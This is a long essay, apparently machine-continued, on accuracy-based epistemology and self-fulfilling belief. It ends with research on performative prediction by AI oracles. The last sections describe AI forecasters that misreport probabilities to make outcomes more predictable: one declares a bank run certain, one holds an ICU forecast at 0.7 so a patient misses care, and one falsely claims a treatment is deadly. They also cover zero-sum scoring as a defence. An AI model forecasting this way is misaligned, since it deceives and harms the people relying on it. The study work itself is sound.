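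Konek and Levinstein say that their treatment extends to Berker's cases, and it does give the right verdicts. The scientist's evidence is against God's existence, so he ought to rate a state of disbelief as more accurate than his own, whatever the grant would pay for. The man with the daisy ought to prefer a state in which he keeps his 39 beliefs about himself and is much less sure that she loves him. As with Emily, it doesn't matter that being in that state would make some of the 39 false.

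But in these cases the verdict depends mostly on the phrase "given her evidence". Once the scientist believes in God, his own credences favor the belief, and there is no known chance he could use to correct them. He counts as irrational only because his evidence still supports atheism. Konek and Levinstein also admit that Deference to Chance would give the wrong answer if the imps rewarded Emily for false credences about the chances themselves, and they don't offer it as a general principle. An evidentialist could say that they have described following the evidence and added a measure of accuracy.

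### An expected value that isn't one

In *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Carr finds the same difficulty in the wider attempt to derive rules of rationality from accuracy. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argued that people maximize expected accuracy if they update by conditionalization, which means that their credence in a proposition after learning *E* equals their earlier credence in it given *E*. Such proofs use Savage's formula, but Carr points out that the formula scores a set of credences even in worlds where nobody has them, so it doesn't measure how accurate a person could expect to be.

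In Carr's example, as in Bob's leap, your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. If your credence starts at 0.5, Savage's formula gives certainty an expected loss of 0.5, although you know that if you became certain, you would succeed and your loss would be 0. If you already know what a quantity will be, its expected value should be that figure.

The problem arises even when confidence has no effect on the body. Suppose you think it is 50 percent likely that in an hour you will be sure it will rain. You will be more accurate then if you are right about your own state of mind. But if you apply the formula now, a credence of 0.5 about that future state scores better than certainty either way (0.25 against 0.5, where lower is better), even if you would be certain only when you were correct.

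Carr concludes that accuracy theorists face a dilemma. If they use a real expected value, they can say that rational people aim at accuracy, but they lose conditionalization and sometimes even the laws of probability. If they keep Savage's formula, they keep those rules but can no longer justify them by saying we should try to be accurate. Carr prefers to keep the formula, but thinks it still needs a justification. On this view, the formula evaluates a set of credences as a mathematical object, not as anyone's act or state of mind.

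Konek and Levinstein's point about fitting the world may provide that justification. They compare two ways to give your partner a birthday present she wants. You could pay attention to what she likes and buy that, or you could buy socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks. The pill is more reliable, but it produces the match in the wrong way. They say that epistemic rules, like paying attention to what she likes, are a good means to their goal in the right way, because they promote accuracy by fitting beliefs to the world.

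The comparison is persuasive, but it supports Carr's diagnosis. Someone who cared only about the match between presents and desires would use the pill. We object to using it because we also care how the match comes about. If Emily should refuse the bribe for a similar reason, accuracy isn't the only thing that matters to epistemic rationality.

Konek and Levinstein still call their view consequentialist, because the accuracy of states fully determines which states are rational. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* uses the term "restricted consequentialism" for theories that rank options by their value but ignore what those options cause. Its example is Isaac Levi's theory, on which a scientist should accept the more probable and more informative of two hypotheses even if accepting the other would open the way to a valuable research project. Joyce and Weatherson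 doubt that "consequentialism" is a good name for such a view, since its rule is to have the credences that best track the truth right now. Epistemic consequentialism in its usual form implies that Emily has reason to make any change she knows would make her more accurate. On the restricted view, she may have no epistemic reason to make it.

### Taking the bribe

Richard Pettigrew defends the unrestricted view. He grants that it seems wrong for Emily to deny what she sees, but argues that we can explain why it seems wrong without supposing that it is wrong.

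*Daniel J Singer, Right Belief and True Belief*, in the BJPS Review of Books, describes a defense of this kind by Singer. He argues that our beliefs so rarely affect the facts that we get used to assuming that "truth begets truth" and to treating a belief as right whenever it is true. We then keep applying this rule of thumb in the few cases where it fails.

That is a plausible account of where the intuition comes from, but Emily's denial still seems irrational even though we know, by stipulation, that the rule of thumb fails in her case. This doesn't refute Singer, since an optical illusion also persists after we measure the lines. But we have no independent way to check whether Emily is rational, as we do with the lines when we use a ruler.

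Singer also separates right belief from rational and justified belief. He borrows from ethics the idea of a sophisticated consequentialist, someone who does more good by not always aiming at it. A man who helps his friends out of affection may do more for them than one who calculates the benefits each time. Similarly, people may be most accurate overall if they are disposed to follow their evidence and never look for bribes. Emily would then do the wrong thing in the garden because of a disposition she is right to have, much as Parfit's father does irrational things because of a drug he was rational to take.

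This removes much of the discomfort, since we can say that taking the bribe is right without calling it rational. It also covers the scientist and the man with the daisy. But Greaves asked whether accuracy explains which credences are rational, and a theory of right belief doesn't settle that.

### The truth fairy

*The Truth Fairy and the Indirect Epistemic Consequentialist* (Elstein and Jenkins 2020) describes a powerful fairy who will give you a great many true beliefs if you accept a proposition for which you have no evidence either way.

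The offer is hard to refuse even if we count every proposition. Suppose your credence in the fairy's proposition is 0.5. She asks you to raise it to 0.9, and in return she will tell you the truth about ten other questions on which your credence is also 0.5. Over the 2,048 possible states, your loss is now about 0.9995. If you accept, it will be 0.02 if her proposition is true and 1.62 if it is false, for an average of 0.82. You would do better to refuse only if she asked for a credence very close to 1. On Joyce and Weatherson's measure, then, Emily does better to refuse the full bribe, but she would usually do better to accept if the fairy asked for a smaller change in belief.

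Elstein and Jenkins are interested in the offer because of a proposal by Crispin Wright. He holds that we are entitled to accept some basic assumptions without evidence, for example that there is an external world, because we couldn't investigate anything without them. The offer raises a problem for one natural defence of this view, which is that the assumptions make many true beliefs possible. Accepting the fairy's proposition would do the same, but that doesn't seem to make accepting it rational.

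Elstein and Jenkins instead suggest an indirect form of consequentialism, in which we judge general rules or methods by how much accuracy they produce, and then judge each belief by whether it follows a good rule. A rule of believing what the evidence supports does well in general, so following it can mean turning the fairy down. Elstein and Jenkins think the best rule would include an exception for assumptions like Wright's, which everyone needs all the time.

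The difficulty, familiar from ethics, is that if one exception improves a rule, others may too. "Follow the evidence, unless a truth fairy makes you an offer" produces more accuracy than "follow the evidence" where there are truth fairies, and just as much where there are none. An indirect consequentialist who adopts the better rule still has to accept the offer. One who keeps the simpler rule needs a reason other than accuracy, such as that people can't reliably recognize the exceptions. That may be true of most people, but not of Emily, who knows exactly how the imps will respond.

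Berker has a different objection to indirect theories. The best known of these is process reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Berker imagines someone who, whenever he considers a whole number, concludes that it isn't prime. Only 78,498 of the numbers up to a million are prime, so he is right about 92 percent of them, and he does even better with larger numbers because primes become rarer. His method is therefore very reliable, and process reliabilism implies that he is justified in believing that 7 isn't prime.

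A reliabilist can answer that we should describe the process more narrowly, as the one the man uses for small numbers, where it often fails. Berker replies that, however narrowly we describe a process, we can construct another case in which its many successes excuse an obvious mistake. Konek and Levinstein avoid this problem because they assess a person's credences directly rather than the method that produced them. Anyone who can divide 7 by the smaller numbers has conclusive evidence that it is prime, so the man ought to prefer a state in which he believes that 7 is prime, however often he is right about other numbers.

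## What should one believe when every belief, or none, would prove itself right?

Bob's chance of clearing the chasm equals his credence that he will clear it, whatever that credence is. Alice's boss prefers people who lack confidence, so her credence that she will be promoted matches her chance of promotion only if it is 1/2. Some people are worse off than either, because any credence they adopt would produce a chance that differs from it.

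A graph shows how these cases are related. Its horizontal axis is the agent's credence in an event, and its vertical axis is the chance the event would have if the agent held that credence. Both axes run from 0 to 1, so credence and chance are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A fixed point is a credence at which the line for the chance meets this diagonal.

Alice's line falls from 1 to 0 and crosses the diagonal, where chance equals credence, only once, while Bob's line lies along the diagonal, so every credence fits. If the chance of recovery for Rinard's patient rises steadily from 5 to 20 percent as their credence *x* rises from 0 to 1, the chance is 0.05 + 0.15*x*. Full confidence would make recovery four times as likely as no confidence, but the only credence that equals the chance is still low, at about 0.06.

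If the chance changes continuously with her credence, there is at least one fixed point. The line starts on or above the diagonal, because no chance is below 0, and ends on or below it, because no chance is above 1, so an unbroken line has to meet the diagonal. A line with a jump may not meet it. Suppose Alice has a stricter boss, who will certainly promote her if her credence is below 1/2 and certainly won't if it is 1/2 or more. The line then runs along the top of the square, drops to the bottom at 1/2, and never touches the diagonal.

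A fixed point is a credence equal to the chance it produces, and there can be none only if the chance jumps downward as credence rises. If the chance never falls as credence rises, its graph can't jump from above the diagonal, where chance equals credence, to below it, so there is always at least one fixed point and there may be many. If the chance never rises as credence rises, there is at most one.

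### When every credence fits

Konek and Levinstein, who assess belief states without counting their effects, think any credence is rational for Bob. Whatever credence he has, he knows it equals his chance of success, so he expects no other credence to be more accurate. Under Greaves's theories, which include the effects, only 0 and 1 are rational, because those credences make the result predictable.

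In a more realistic case, a little confidence might make little difference, while moderate confidence might help a lot. Suppose a climber whose credence in success is *x* has a chance of success of 3*x*² − 2*x*³, which has fixed points at 0, 1/2 and 1. If her credence is 0.6, her chance is about 0.65. If she follows this evidence and raises her credence to match, her chance rises to about 0.72, and if she keeps adjusting, she approaches certainty of success. A climber who starts at 0.4 and also follows her evidence at every step approaches certainty that she will fall.

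It is less clear what evidence Bob has before he forms an opinion. Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, calls a belief self-fulfilling if it is true because the person holds it. A good observer's beliefs may also always be true, but only because they depend on the facts. Bob can be sure that he will be right if he becomes certain of success, and equally sure that he will be right if he becomes certain of failure. So he has excellent evidence that his belief will be true, but none about which belief to form.

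This seems to support permissivism, the view that a single body of evidence can make more than one attitude rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with the Uniqueness Thesis, which says the evidence always makes exactly one attitude rational. Thomas Kelly has pointed out that James's two aims already lead to permissivism about outright belief. Suppose two people have a credence of 0.65 in some claim. If one of them thinks a false belief is 1.5 times as bad as a true one is good, her threshold for believing is 0.6, so she should believe the claim. If the other thinks a false belief is twice as bad, his threshold is 2/3, so he should suspend judgment. These two people have the same credence, whereas in Bob's case the evidence seems to allow different credences.

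A defender of uniqueness can reply that people with different credences don't have the same evidence. Konek and Levinstein assume that Bob knows his own credence. If it is 0.9, he has evidence that his chance is 0.9, and if it is 0.2, he has evidence that his chance is 0.2, so only one credence is rational in each situation. But Bob gets this evidence only by settling on a credence, so it can't help him choose one. Two people could arrive at the edge with the same information and rationally form different credences there, which is most of what a permissivist wants to show.

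Since the evidence doesn't settle which credence Bob should have, perhaps the benefit of success can. In the earlier model of the millionaire's offer, moving from the credence *e* that the evidence supports to a credence *x* carries a penalty of *k*(*x* − *e*)². Once Bob adopts a credence, his evidence supports it, so the penalty is zero however large *k* is, and even the smallest benefit is enough to decide between credences. An evidentialist can accept this, because Bob never believes anything against his evidence. One who agrees with Shah will add that the benefit explains why Bob has this permitted credence instead of another but isn't a reason for the belief.

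The same defense doesn't cover every useful belief that affects the facts. The forum post *Hyperstition as the Natural Enemy of Rationality* describes a case where believing you can become a millionaire makes you one, while believing you can become a trillionaire gets you a hundred billion dollars. The second belief pays much better, but it is false. One commenter objects that the post conflates beliefs that make themselves true with false beliefs that happen to be useful, and that only the latter must conflict with rationality. That seems right. When there are several fixed points, you can pick one for its benefits without going against the evidence, but those benefits can't make any other credence a fixed point.

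### Deciding what will be true

Antill rejects pragmatic reasons for belief but thinks Bob can have a real reason to expect success. He contrasts pragmatic reasons with what he calls optimistic reasons, which show that it would be good if the belief were true. If a mind reader will pay Bob to be certain he will fall, the money is a pragmatic reason. The fact that Bob would reach the other side alive is an optimistic reason to believe he will succeed.

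Antill argues that when Bob sees that the result depends on what he concludes, he can work out what will happen by deciding it. Believing something because it would be nice is usually wishful thinking, but Bob's reasoning is similar to what people do when they weigh the reasons for staying at home tonight, decide to stay, and so know where they will be.

Antill goes further and says that people make an epistemic mistake if they don't believe what would be best if true. This is hard to accept in Bob's case. If he is certain that he will fall, his belief is bad because it kills him, but it is true and he has conclusive evidence for it.

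The philosopher David Velleman calls the freedom we have in such cases epistemic freedom. Someone choosing between tea and coffee may conclude "I will have tea" even if they have ordered coffee every day for a year, because reaching the conclusion can make it true. Velleman thinks this is why the future seems open to us, and that it would seem open even if earlier events had determined our choices.

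Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, connect this idea with the dispute between Levi and James Joyce over whether people can have credences about a choice while they are making it. Levi, like Wolfgang Spohn, thinks they can't. In his phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. One argument for this view uses Ramsey's method of measuring credences by bets. Suppose you are deciding whether to go to a party and someone offers you a bet that pays $10 if you go. If your credence that you will go is 0.7, the bet should be worth $7 to you. But you can collect the $10 by going. The offer makes the party more attractive, so your response to it shows what you want, not how likely you think you are to go.

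Rabinowicz replies that the argument shows only that bets can't measure these credences. Liu and Price agree that we can define credence in a way that lets people have them. For example, if you carried a digital assistant that estimated how likely you were to go to a party, we could count its estimates among your opinions. They think the dispute is largely about words, since Joyce counts as beliefs some states that Ramsey would have called intentions. Joyce also accepts that while you are deliberating, you may ignore evidence about what you are likely to do. Liu and Price explain this by the transparency that Shah discussed for belief, because you answer the question of whether you will go to the party by considering whether to go.

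This freedom applies only to a choice you are making now. Ramsey observed that a person can ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?" about their own future conduct, but only by treating their future self as a separate person. A smoker who has given up nine times before should take those attempts into account when predicting how the tenth will go. Bob's case has something in common with both choosing and predicting. He is about to jump, but he can't choose to land as he can choose to jump, so his confidence has to help bring about the landing, as a decision normally would.

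### A student who expects to fail

Accuracy theories also face cases in which a credence is self-fulfilling but the evidence seems to favor a different one. Marxen, in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, describes Sony, who has to take a course on mathematical proofs. He will do well if he does some unpleasant preparation, but whenever he is highly confident that something will go badly, he can't bring himself to prepare for it. His history suggests a 50 percent chance that he will avoid this pessimism, so he should apparently have a credence of 1/2 that he will do badly. That credence has a loss of 0.25 whatever happens. If he were certain that he would do badly, he would almost certainly be right, so his expected loss would be close to zero. A theory that counts the effects of adopting a credence therefore favors certainty that he will do badly over the credence his evidence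 seems to support.

The case depends on whether Sony could still become pessimistic, given his present credence. If a credence of 1/2 today means that he has already avoided the pessimism, he will prepare and do well, so 1/2 is much too high. It fits his evidence only if he might still become pessimistic later. In that case, he has one fixed point at 1/2 and another close to 1, and the theory gives him a reason to leave the one that his history supports. This objection is stronger than the one from Bob's case, because Bob's evidence doesn't favor any credence.

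Pettigrew's defense of accuracy theories, as Marxen reports it, resembles Singer's. Pettigrew argues that we judge credences by whether they fit the evidence because that is much easier than calculating expected accuracy, and that this misleads us only in bizarre cases. His defense is plausible for the example of a garden full of children who read minds, but less so for a student who dreads a course. Marxen thinks accuracy theories give the wrong answer in many ordinary situations.

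Konek and Levinstein avoid the problem by ignoring the effects of having a credence, but Marxen thinks they can't do this and still treat the rules of rationality as means to accuracy. He gives the example of a car trader choosing between a new car and a used one with the same market value. The new car will lose value as soon as the trader buys it. A trader who wants valuable cars should consider that loss, even though a car's value doesn't consist in how it came to have that value. So Konek and Levinstein can't justify their restriction just by claiming that accuracy is what makes credences good. They also need to claim that credences should fit the world and not the other way round.

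### When no credence fits

The philosopher Michael Caie used a relative of the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true") to argue that a rational person may have to violate the laws of probability. Let π be the sentence "My credence in π is below 1/2". If your credence in π is below 1/2, π is true, and you should be certain that it is true. If your credence is 1/2 or more, π is false, and you should be certain that it is false. Alice has the same problem with her stricter boss.

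Suppose you want to be as accurate as possible about π and its negation, and your credences in them are *a* and *b*. If *a* is below 1/2, π is true and your total loss is

(1 − *a*)² + *b*²

which is always more than 0.25. If *a* is 1/2 or more, π is false and your total loss is

*a*² + (1 − *b*)²

Your total loss is lowest, at 0.25, when *a* is 1/2 and *b* is 1. These credences add up to 1.5, but the laws of probability require credences in a proposition and its negation to add up to 1. If you obey the laws, your total loss is 2(1 − *a*)² when *a* is below 1/2 and 2*a*² otherwise, so it is at least 0.5.

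The usual accuracy argument for the laws of probability fails here because adopting credences that are more accurate in every state of the world can change which state is actual.

| Credences in π and its negation | Loss if π is true | Loss if π is false | Loss if you adopt them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 and 3/4 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

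Credences of 1/4 and 3/4 have a lower loss than 1/2 and 1 in both middle columns. But anyone who adopts them makes π true and ends up with a loss of 1.125.

Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, argues that if we follow Caie in judging credences by the last column, we have to accept much more than a violation of the laws of probability:

- Take the sentence "My credence in this sentence is at most 1/2". The most accurate credence to adopt is 1/2, which makes the sentence true. You are then only 50 percent confident of something that is true of your own credence.
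- Take a sentence that is true if and only if your credence in it is between −1/4 and 1/2. Unless we rule out negative credences from the start, the best one is −1/4, which makes the sentence false at a loss of only 1/16.
- If you have credences in π and in a logically equivalent sentence, such as "π or 2 + 2 = 5", you do best with 1/2 in π and 0 in the other.
- Take a sentence that is true if and only if your credence in it is at most 0.5, or is at most 0.6 while your credence in its negation is at least 0.2. Under squared-error loss, the best credences are 0.6 in the sentence and 0.2 in its negation. If the loss is the plain distance from the truth, the best are 0.5 and 0. Campbell-Moore shows that proper scoring rules can disagree with one another in this way too.

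A defender of Caie could borrow Pettigrew's explanation and say that these credences are rational but seem irrational because obeying the laws of probability nearly always makes us more accurate. That explanation might work for a credence of 1/2 in π and 1 in its negation. It is harder to believe when someone has different credences in two sentences that they know to be equivalent.

Campbell-Moore suggests that agents should instead use their current credences to judge other credences. If your credence in π is 1/3, you can see that π is true, so the best credences seem to be 1 in π and 0 in its negation. But if you adopt those, π becomes false, and the best credences seem to be 0 in π and 1 in its negation. If you then adopt those, π becomes true again. No pair of exact credences seems best to the person who has it.

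Konek and Levinstein accept this result. On their view, Alice is irrational under the stricter boss whatever she believes about her promotion, and they think the same thing can happen with preferences. Betsy can press button A or button B to have money put into her bank account. Sensors detect which button she prefers, and that button pays $50 while the other pays $100. If she has no preference, A pays $10 and B pays nothing. So whether she prefers A, B or neither, she ought to have a different preference. Konek and Levinstein blame the world for this, not their account of rationality.

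That is a fair answer to the complaint that rationality must always be achievable, but it doesn't tell Alice which irrational credence to have. One could rank her possible credences by how far each is from the chance it produces. A credence of 1/2 is off by 1/2, and every other credence is off by more.

### Indeterminate credences

Another response is to give up exact credences. Someone who is "50 to 70 percent sure" that they turned off the gas has an imprecise credence, which philosophers usually represent as a set of exact credences. In *Imprecise probabilities and undermining scenarios* (2018), Campbell-Moore recommends imprecise credences for people who would want to change any exact credence as soon as they had it.

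For example, suppose the set {0, 1} represents your attitude to π. Credence 0 would make π true, which leads to credence 1, and credence 1 would make π false, which leads back to credence 0. The set as a whole therefore stays the same, and in that sense it is a fixed point.

This works best if it is also indeterminate whether π is true. Alice's promotion can't be indeterminate, because her boss either promotes her or doesn't. Suppose he promotes everyone who doesn't have a definite credence of at least 1/2. If Alice makes her credence imprecise, he will promote her. Once she knows this, she has conclusive evidence for the promotion, and if she follows that evidence, he won't promote her.

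*Belief and rational indeterminacy* puts the indeterminacy in the rules of rationality instead of in the agent's attitude. The paper argues that it can be indeterminate which attitudes a person may or must have towards the sentence "I do not believe that this is true". This avoids saying that every attitude is definitely irrational, but it gives no more help in deciding what to believe than calling the case a dilemma would.

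A reasoner can also avoid the problem by not knowing its own credences exactly. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a method by which a computer can assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them day by day. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) considers a version of Caie's sentence that is true if and only if the method gives it a probability below 50 percent on a particular day. As the chosen day gets later, the probability the sentence receives on that day approaches 50 percent. The method can estimate its own probabilities accurately, but only to within a small margin, so it can't determine which side of 50 percent this one is on. Conditional on its future probability being exactly 50 percent, the method gives the sentence a very low probability. Conditional only on its future probability being extremely close to 50 percent, it gives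 the sentence a probability of about 50 percent.

A similar margin of error would help Alice. Suppose the stricter boss can't read her confidence perfectly, so that her chance of promotion falls in a straight line from 1 at a credence of 0.49 to 0 at a credence of 0.51. Her chance no longer jumps, and it equals her credence at 1/2. Since no real boss can distinguish a credence of 0.4999 from one of 0.5, people may rarely lack a fixed point. But this doesn't remove Caie's conflict between accuracy and the laws of probability. If Alice has a credence of 1/2 in both the promotion and its negation, her total loss is 0.5. If she has a credence of 0.51 in the promotion and 1 in its negation, her total loss is about 0.26.

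## Can a forecaster be honest when its forecast changes the outcome?

Alice's boss responds to her private confidence, but readers of a forecast respond to the published number, and their actions can make the forecast true or false. If a newspaper predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The forecaster may know exactly how likely failure is once the prediction is published and still get a better score by publishing a different number.

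The problem matters for oracle AI. An oracle answers questions and makes forecasts but doesn't pursue goals of its own in the world, so it might be safer than a system that acts. A proper scoring rule looks like a good way to train one because it rewards accurate probabilities. But people consult an oracle in order to act on its answers, so a useful oracle affects the world through its readers. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives everyday examples of this kind of forecasting, which is called performative prediction. Forecasts of inflation change what consumers do, which changes inflation. Forecasts of crime change where the police go, and forecasts of mortality change who gets medical care.

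### Optimal forecasts and stable forecasts

Write *f*(*p*) for the chance that an event has if the forecaster publishes the probability *p*. The expected squared-error loss is then

*f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)) + (*p* − *f*(*p*))²

The first term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the event's chance. A forecaster predicting rain can change only the second term, but one whose forecast affects the outcome can change both.

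A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score of all forecasts, counting each forecast's effect on the event. It is performatively stable if it has the best expected score when the chance of the event is held at the value that forecast produces. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best forecast of a fixed chance is the chance itself, so the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, meaning the forecasts that equal the chance they produce. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because readers can take such forecasts at face value.

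Suppose that the chance is 0.3 + 0.25*p*. The only fixed point is 0.40, where the expected loss is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.2400. If the forecaster publishes 0.35 instead, the chance falls to 0.3875 and the expected loss is

0.3875 × 0.6125 + 0.0375² = 0.23734 + 0.00141 = 0.23875

Lowering the forecast from the honest 0.40 to 0.35 makes it wrong by almost four percentage points, which adds 0.00141 to the expected penalty. But it also makes the event a little more predictable, which subtracts 0.00266. No other forecast does better than 0.35, and even 0.30 does as well as 0.40.

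A little calculus gives the size of the error in general. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, then

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) × (*p* − ½)

where *f*′(*p*) is the rate at which the chance responds to the forecast. In the example the rate is 0.25 and the forecast is 0.15 below one half, so the forecast is 0.0375 too low. The error disappears only if the forecast has no influence at that point or happens to equal one half. This is why Alice's best credence was honest when her chance was 1 − *x*, with a fixed point at 1/2, but slightly too low when it was 1 − *x*/2.

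Oesterheld and colleagues prove a much more general result, which holds for any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule. If the response curve is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, then with probability 1 no forecast that gives every outcome some chance is both optimal and a fixed point. A forecast can fail to be honest even when its influence is weak and there is only one fixed point.

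### The bank run

Their main example is a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. The chance of a run is

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

so the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the newspaper prints 0.1, most depositors stay calm and the chance is 0.1. If it prints 0.9, most of them panic and the chance is 0.9. Both forecasts are honest and both have an expected loss of 0.09, so a rule that rewards only accuracy treats them as equally good, although one of them probably ruins the bank.

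The AI's expected loss is lowest, at 0.054, if it declares that a run is certain, which raises the chance of a run to 0.946. None of the three does as well. A system that chose its forecasts purely for expected accuracy would therefore announce a run and help to cause it.

### How large the error can be

Under squared-error loss, the formula above implies that the error is at most half the greatest rate at which the chance responds to the forecast, because no probability is more than ½ away from ½. The error can reach this limit. Suppose the honest forecast is 0.875 and the chance moves one fifth as far as the forecast does. The optimal forecast is then 1, although the chance is only 0.9, so the error is 0.1, which is half of one fifth.

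Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, with a randomly generated response in each of 948 cases. The optimal forecast was on average 0.100 away from the probabilities it produced, about the error from moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. It was on average 0.152 away from the fixed point. The simulated worlds were invented, and the forecast often had a lot of influence in them, so these figures don't measure how far off a real forecaster would be. They do show that large errors can arise without carefully chosen examples.

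A different scoring rule can shrink the error if there are only two outcomes. Let *G*(*p*) be the score that an honest forecaster expects when the chance is *p*. For any smooth proper rule, the error of the best forecast is

*f*′(*p*) × *G*′(*p*)/*G*″(*p*)

or in other words the influence of the forecast, multiplied by the slope of *G* and divided by its curvature. If *G* is the exponential function *e*^(*Kp*), its slope divided by its curvature is 1/*K* everywhere, so a large enough *K* makes the error as small as we like.

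The drawback of the exponential rule is that it penalizes misreports very unevenly. If the chance moves at most half as much as the forecast, and we want an error of at most one percentage point, *K* has to be 50. A small misreport then lowers the forecaster's expected score about 4,000 times as much when the chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. A model trained on such a rule might learn to predict well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that keeps the error this small has the same defect. The exponential rule also rewards some honest forecasts more than others. In the bank example, it favors the fixed point at 0.9 because *G* is highest there. A designer could reverse the rule to favor 0.1, but would have to know beforehand which outcome people want.

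With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *G* can be drawn as a curved surface above the triangle of possible forecasts, with contour lines joining points of equal height. To keep the error small, the surface has to curve strongly compared with its slope in every direction, including along each contour line. The contour lines must then bend so sharply that they close into tiny loops. But *G* is shaped like a bowl, so every loop has to surround the same lowest point, and tiny loops around one point can't cover the triangle. With two outcomes there are no contour lines to bend, and the exponential can make the error arbitrarily small.

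### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

Developers could also keep the scoring rule but score each new forecast against the chance that the previous forecast produced. With a strictly proper rule, each new forecast then equals that chance. If a forecast of *p* makes the chance 0.3 + 0.25*p* and the first forecast is 0, the next ones are 0.3, 0.375 and 0.394, approaching the honest forecast of 0.40. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several ordinary training methods also lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. So do prediction markets in which each trader is too small to have much effect on the price.

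Such a forecaster never tries to make the world more predictable, but it doesn't try to avoid bad outcomes either. In the bank example, a first forecast of 0.5 leads to a chance of 0.476, and later forecasts drift down towards 0.1. A first forecast of 0.7 leads to a chance of 0.718, and later forecasts drift up towards 0.9. Whether the bank is likely to survive therefore depends on the forecast at the start of training.

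The method also needs a fixed point to exist. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent chance of dying without the extra care and a 20 percent chance with it. As with Alice's stricter boss, no forecast matches the chance it produces, because any forecast above 0.7 produces a chance of 0.2 and any other produces 0.9. Repeated training therefore swings back and forth between 0.9 and 0.2. A forecaster that takes its influence into account settles on exactly 0.7, the closest it can get to 0.9 without triggering the extra care, and the patient is left with a 90 percent chance of dying. That forecast has an expected loss of 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any forecast that would help the patient.

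Developers who train a model on past data already ignore its influence, since a new forecast can't change an old outcome. Hudson lists four ways in which a model might still come to exploit its influence:

- The model searches through possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score.
- Some other process selects among models, such as competition between companies, and favors those whose forecasts come true.
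- A model trained only on historical data generalizes badly once it makes forecasts that people read.
- Developers build powerful models by some method other than small, gradient-based corrections.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed hiding the forecast from everyone on randomly chosen occasions and scoring only the hidden forecasts. The forecaster then can't influence any outcome that counts towards its score, so it does best to report how likely the event is when nobody reads the forecast.

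This would be 0.9 in the intensive care unit, where patients get ordinary care if nobody reads the forecast. Doctors can use that number to see which patients are in danger without extra help. But the method raises an ethical problem, because some patients must go without care that doctors would have given them had they seen the forecast. It also wastes data, since a unit that seals one forecast in a hundred can learn from only that one. And the forecast describes only what happens if nobody reads it, so a depositor can't use it to find out whether the bank will survive *after* the newspaper comes out.

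### Forecasters that compete

The hospital might instead ask what will happen with and without the extra care, and then choose. If the forecast affects the patient only through the doctors' decision, the answer for each option no longer changes that option's outcome. But a single forecaster can now gain by influencing the decision. Death is 90 percent likely without extra care, which gives an honest forecaster an expected loss of 0.09, and 20 percent likely with it, which gives a loss of 0.16. The forecaster does better if the patient goes without, and it can cause this by claiming that the extra care would raise the chance of death to 95 percent. Nobody will test that claim, because the hospital won't give the care. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if there is one forecaster and the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats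 all outcomes alike can prevent this.

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others. If two forecasters report *x* and *y* for the option that the hospital chooses, and the true chance is *q*, the first one's expected loss minus the second one's is

(*x* − *q*)² − (*y* − *q*)²

The term *q*(1 − *q*), which rewarded predictable outcomes, cancels because both forecasters are scored on the same outcome. If both are honest, each scores zero whichever option the hospital chooses, so neither has a reason to influence the choice.

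The hospital also needs a suitable way to handle disagreement. Suppose it uses the more favorable forecast for each option. If both forecasters claim that extra care carries a 95 percent chance of death, either one can switch to the true 20 percent. The hospital then gives the care, and the honest forecaster wins by 0.75² = 0.5625. If both make the wrong option look too good, either one can likewise win by telling the truth about it, without changing the decision. Hudson proves that the decision-maker takes the best option in every equilibrium, and that among rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind achieve this.

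The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities, and the scheme gives them only weak reasons to be honest about options that nobody takes. The options also have to be specific. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecaster can still influence what they order, for example by predicting that they won't enjoy the more expensive dishes. The scheme also removes only the motive that comes from scoring, so a forecaster that cared about the patient's fate for some other reason could still accept a worse score to change it.

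Hudson tested the idea in a simulated world with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded the models for the effect of their forecasts on a simulated decision-maker. Without competition, the models became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, because they steered it towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy improved and the decision-maker's results kept rising.

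In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training between two slightly different forecasts from the same model removed this behavior faster and more thoroughly than training that ignored the forecast's influence. Nobody has yet shown that the scheme works outside a toy environment.

### People who act on AI forecasts

All of these results depend on how strongly people respond to forecasts. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) studies an extreme case, in which people respond to a forecast they haven't seen. It reports four experiments with a total of 1,305 participants. Most of the experiments were based on Newcomb's problem, with real money. One box always held $1. The other held $3 if an "AI system" had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

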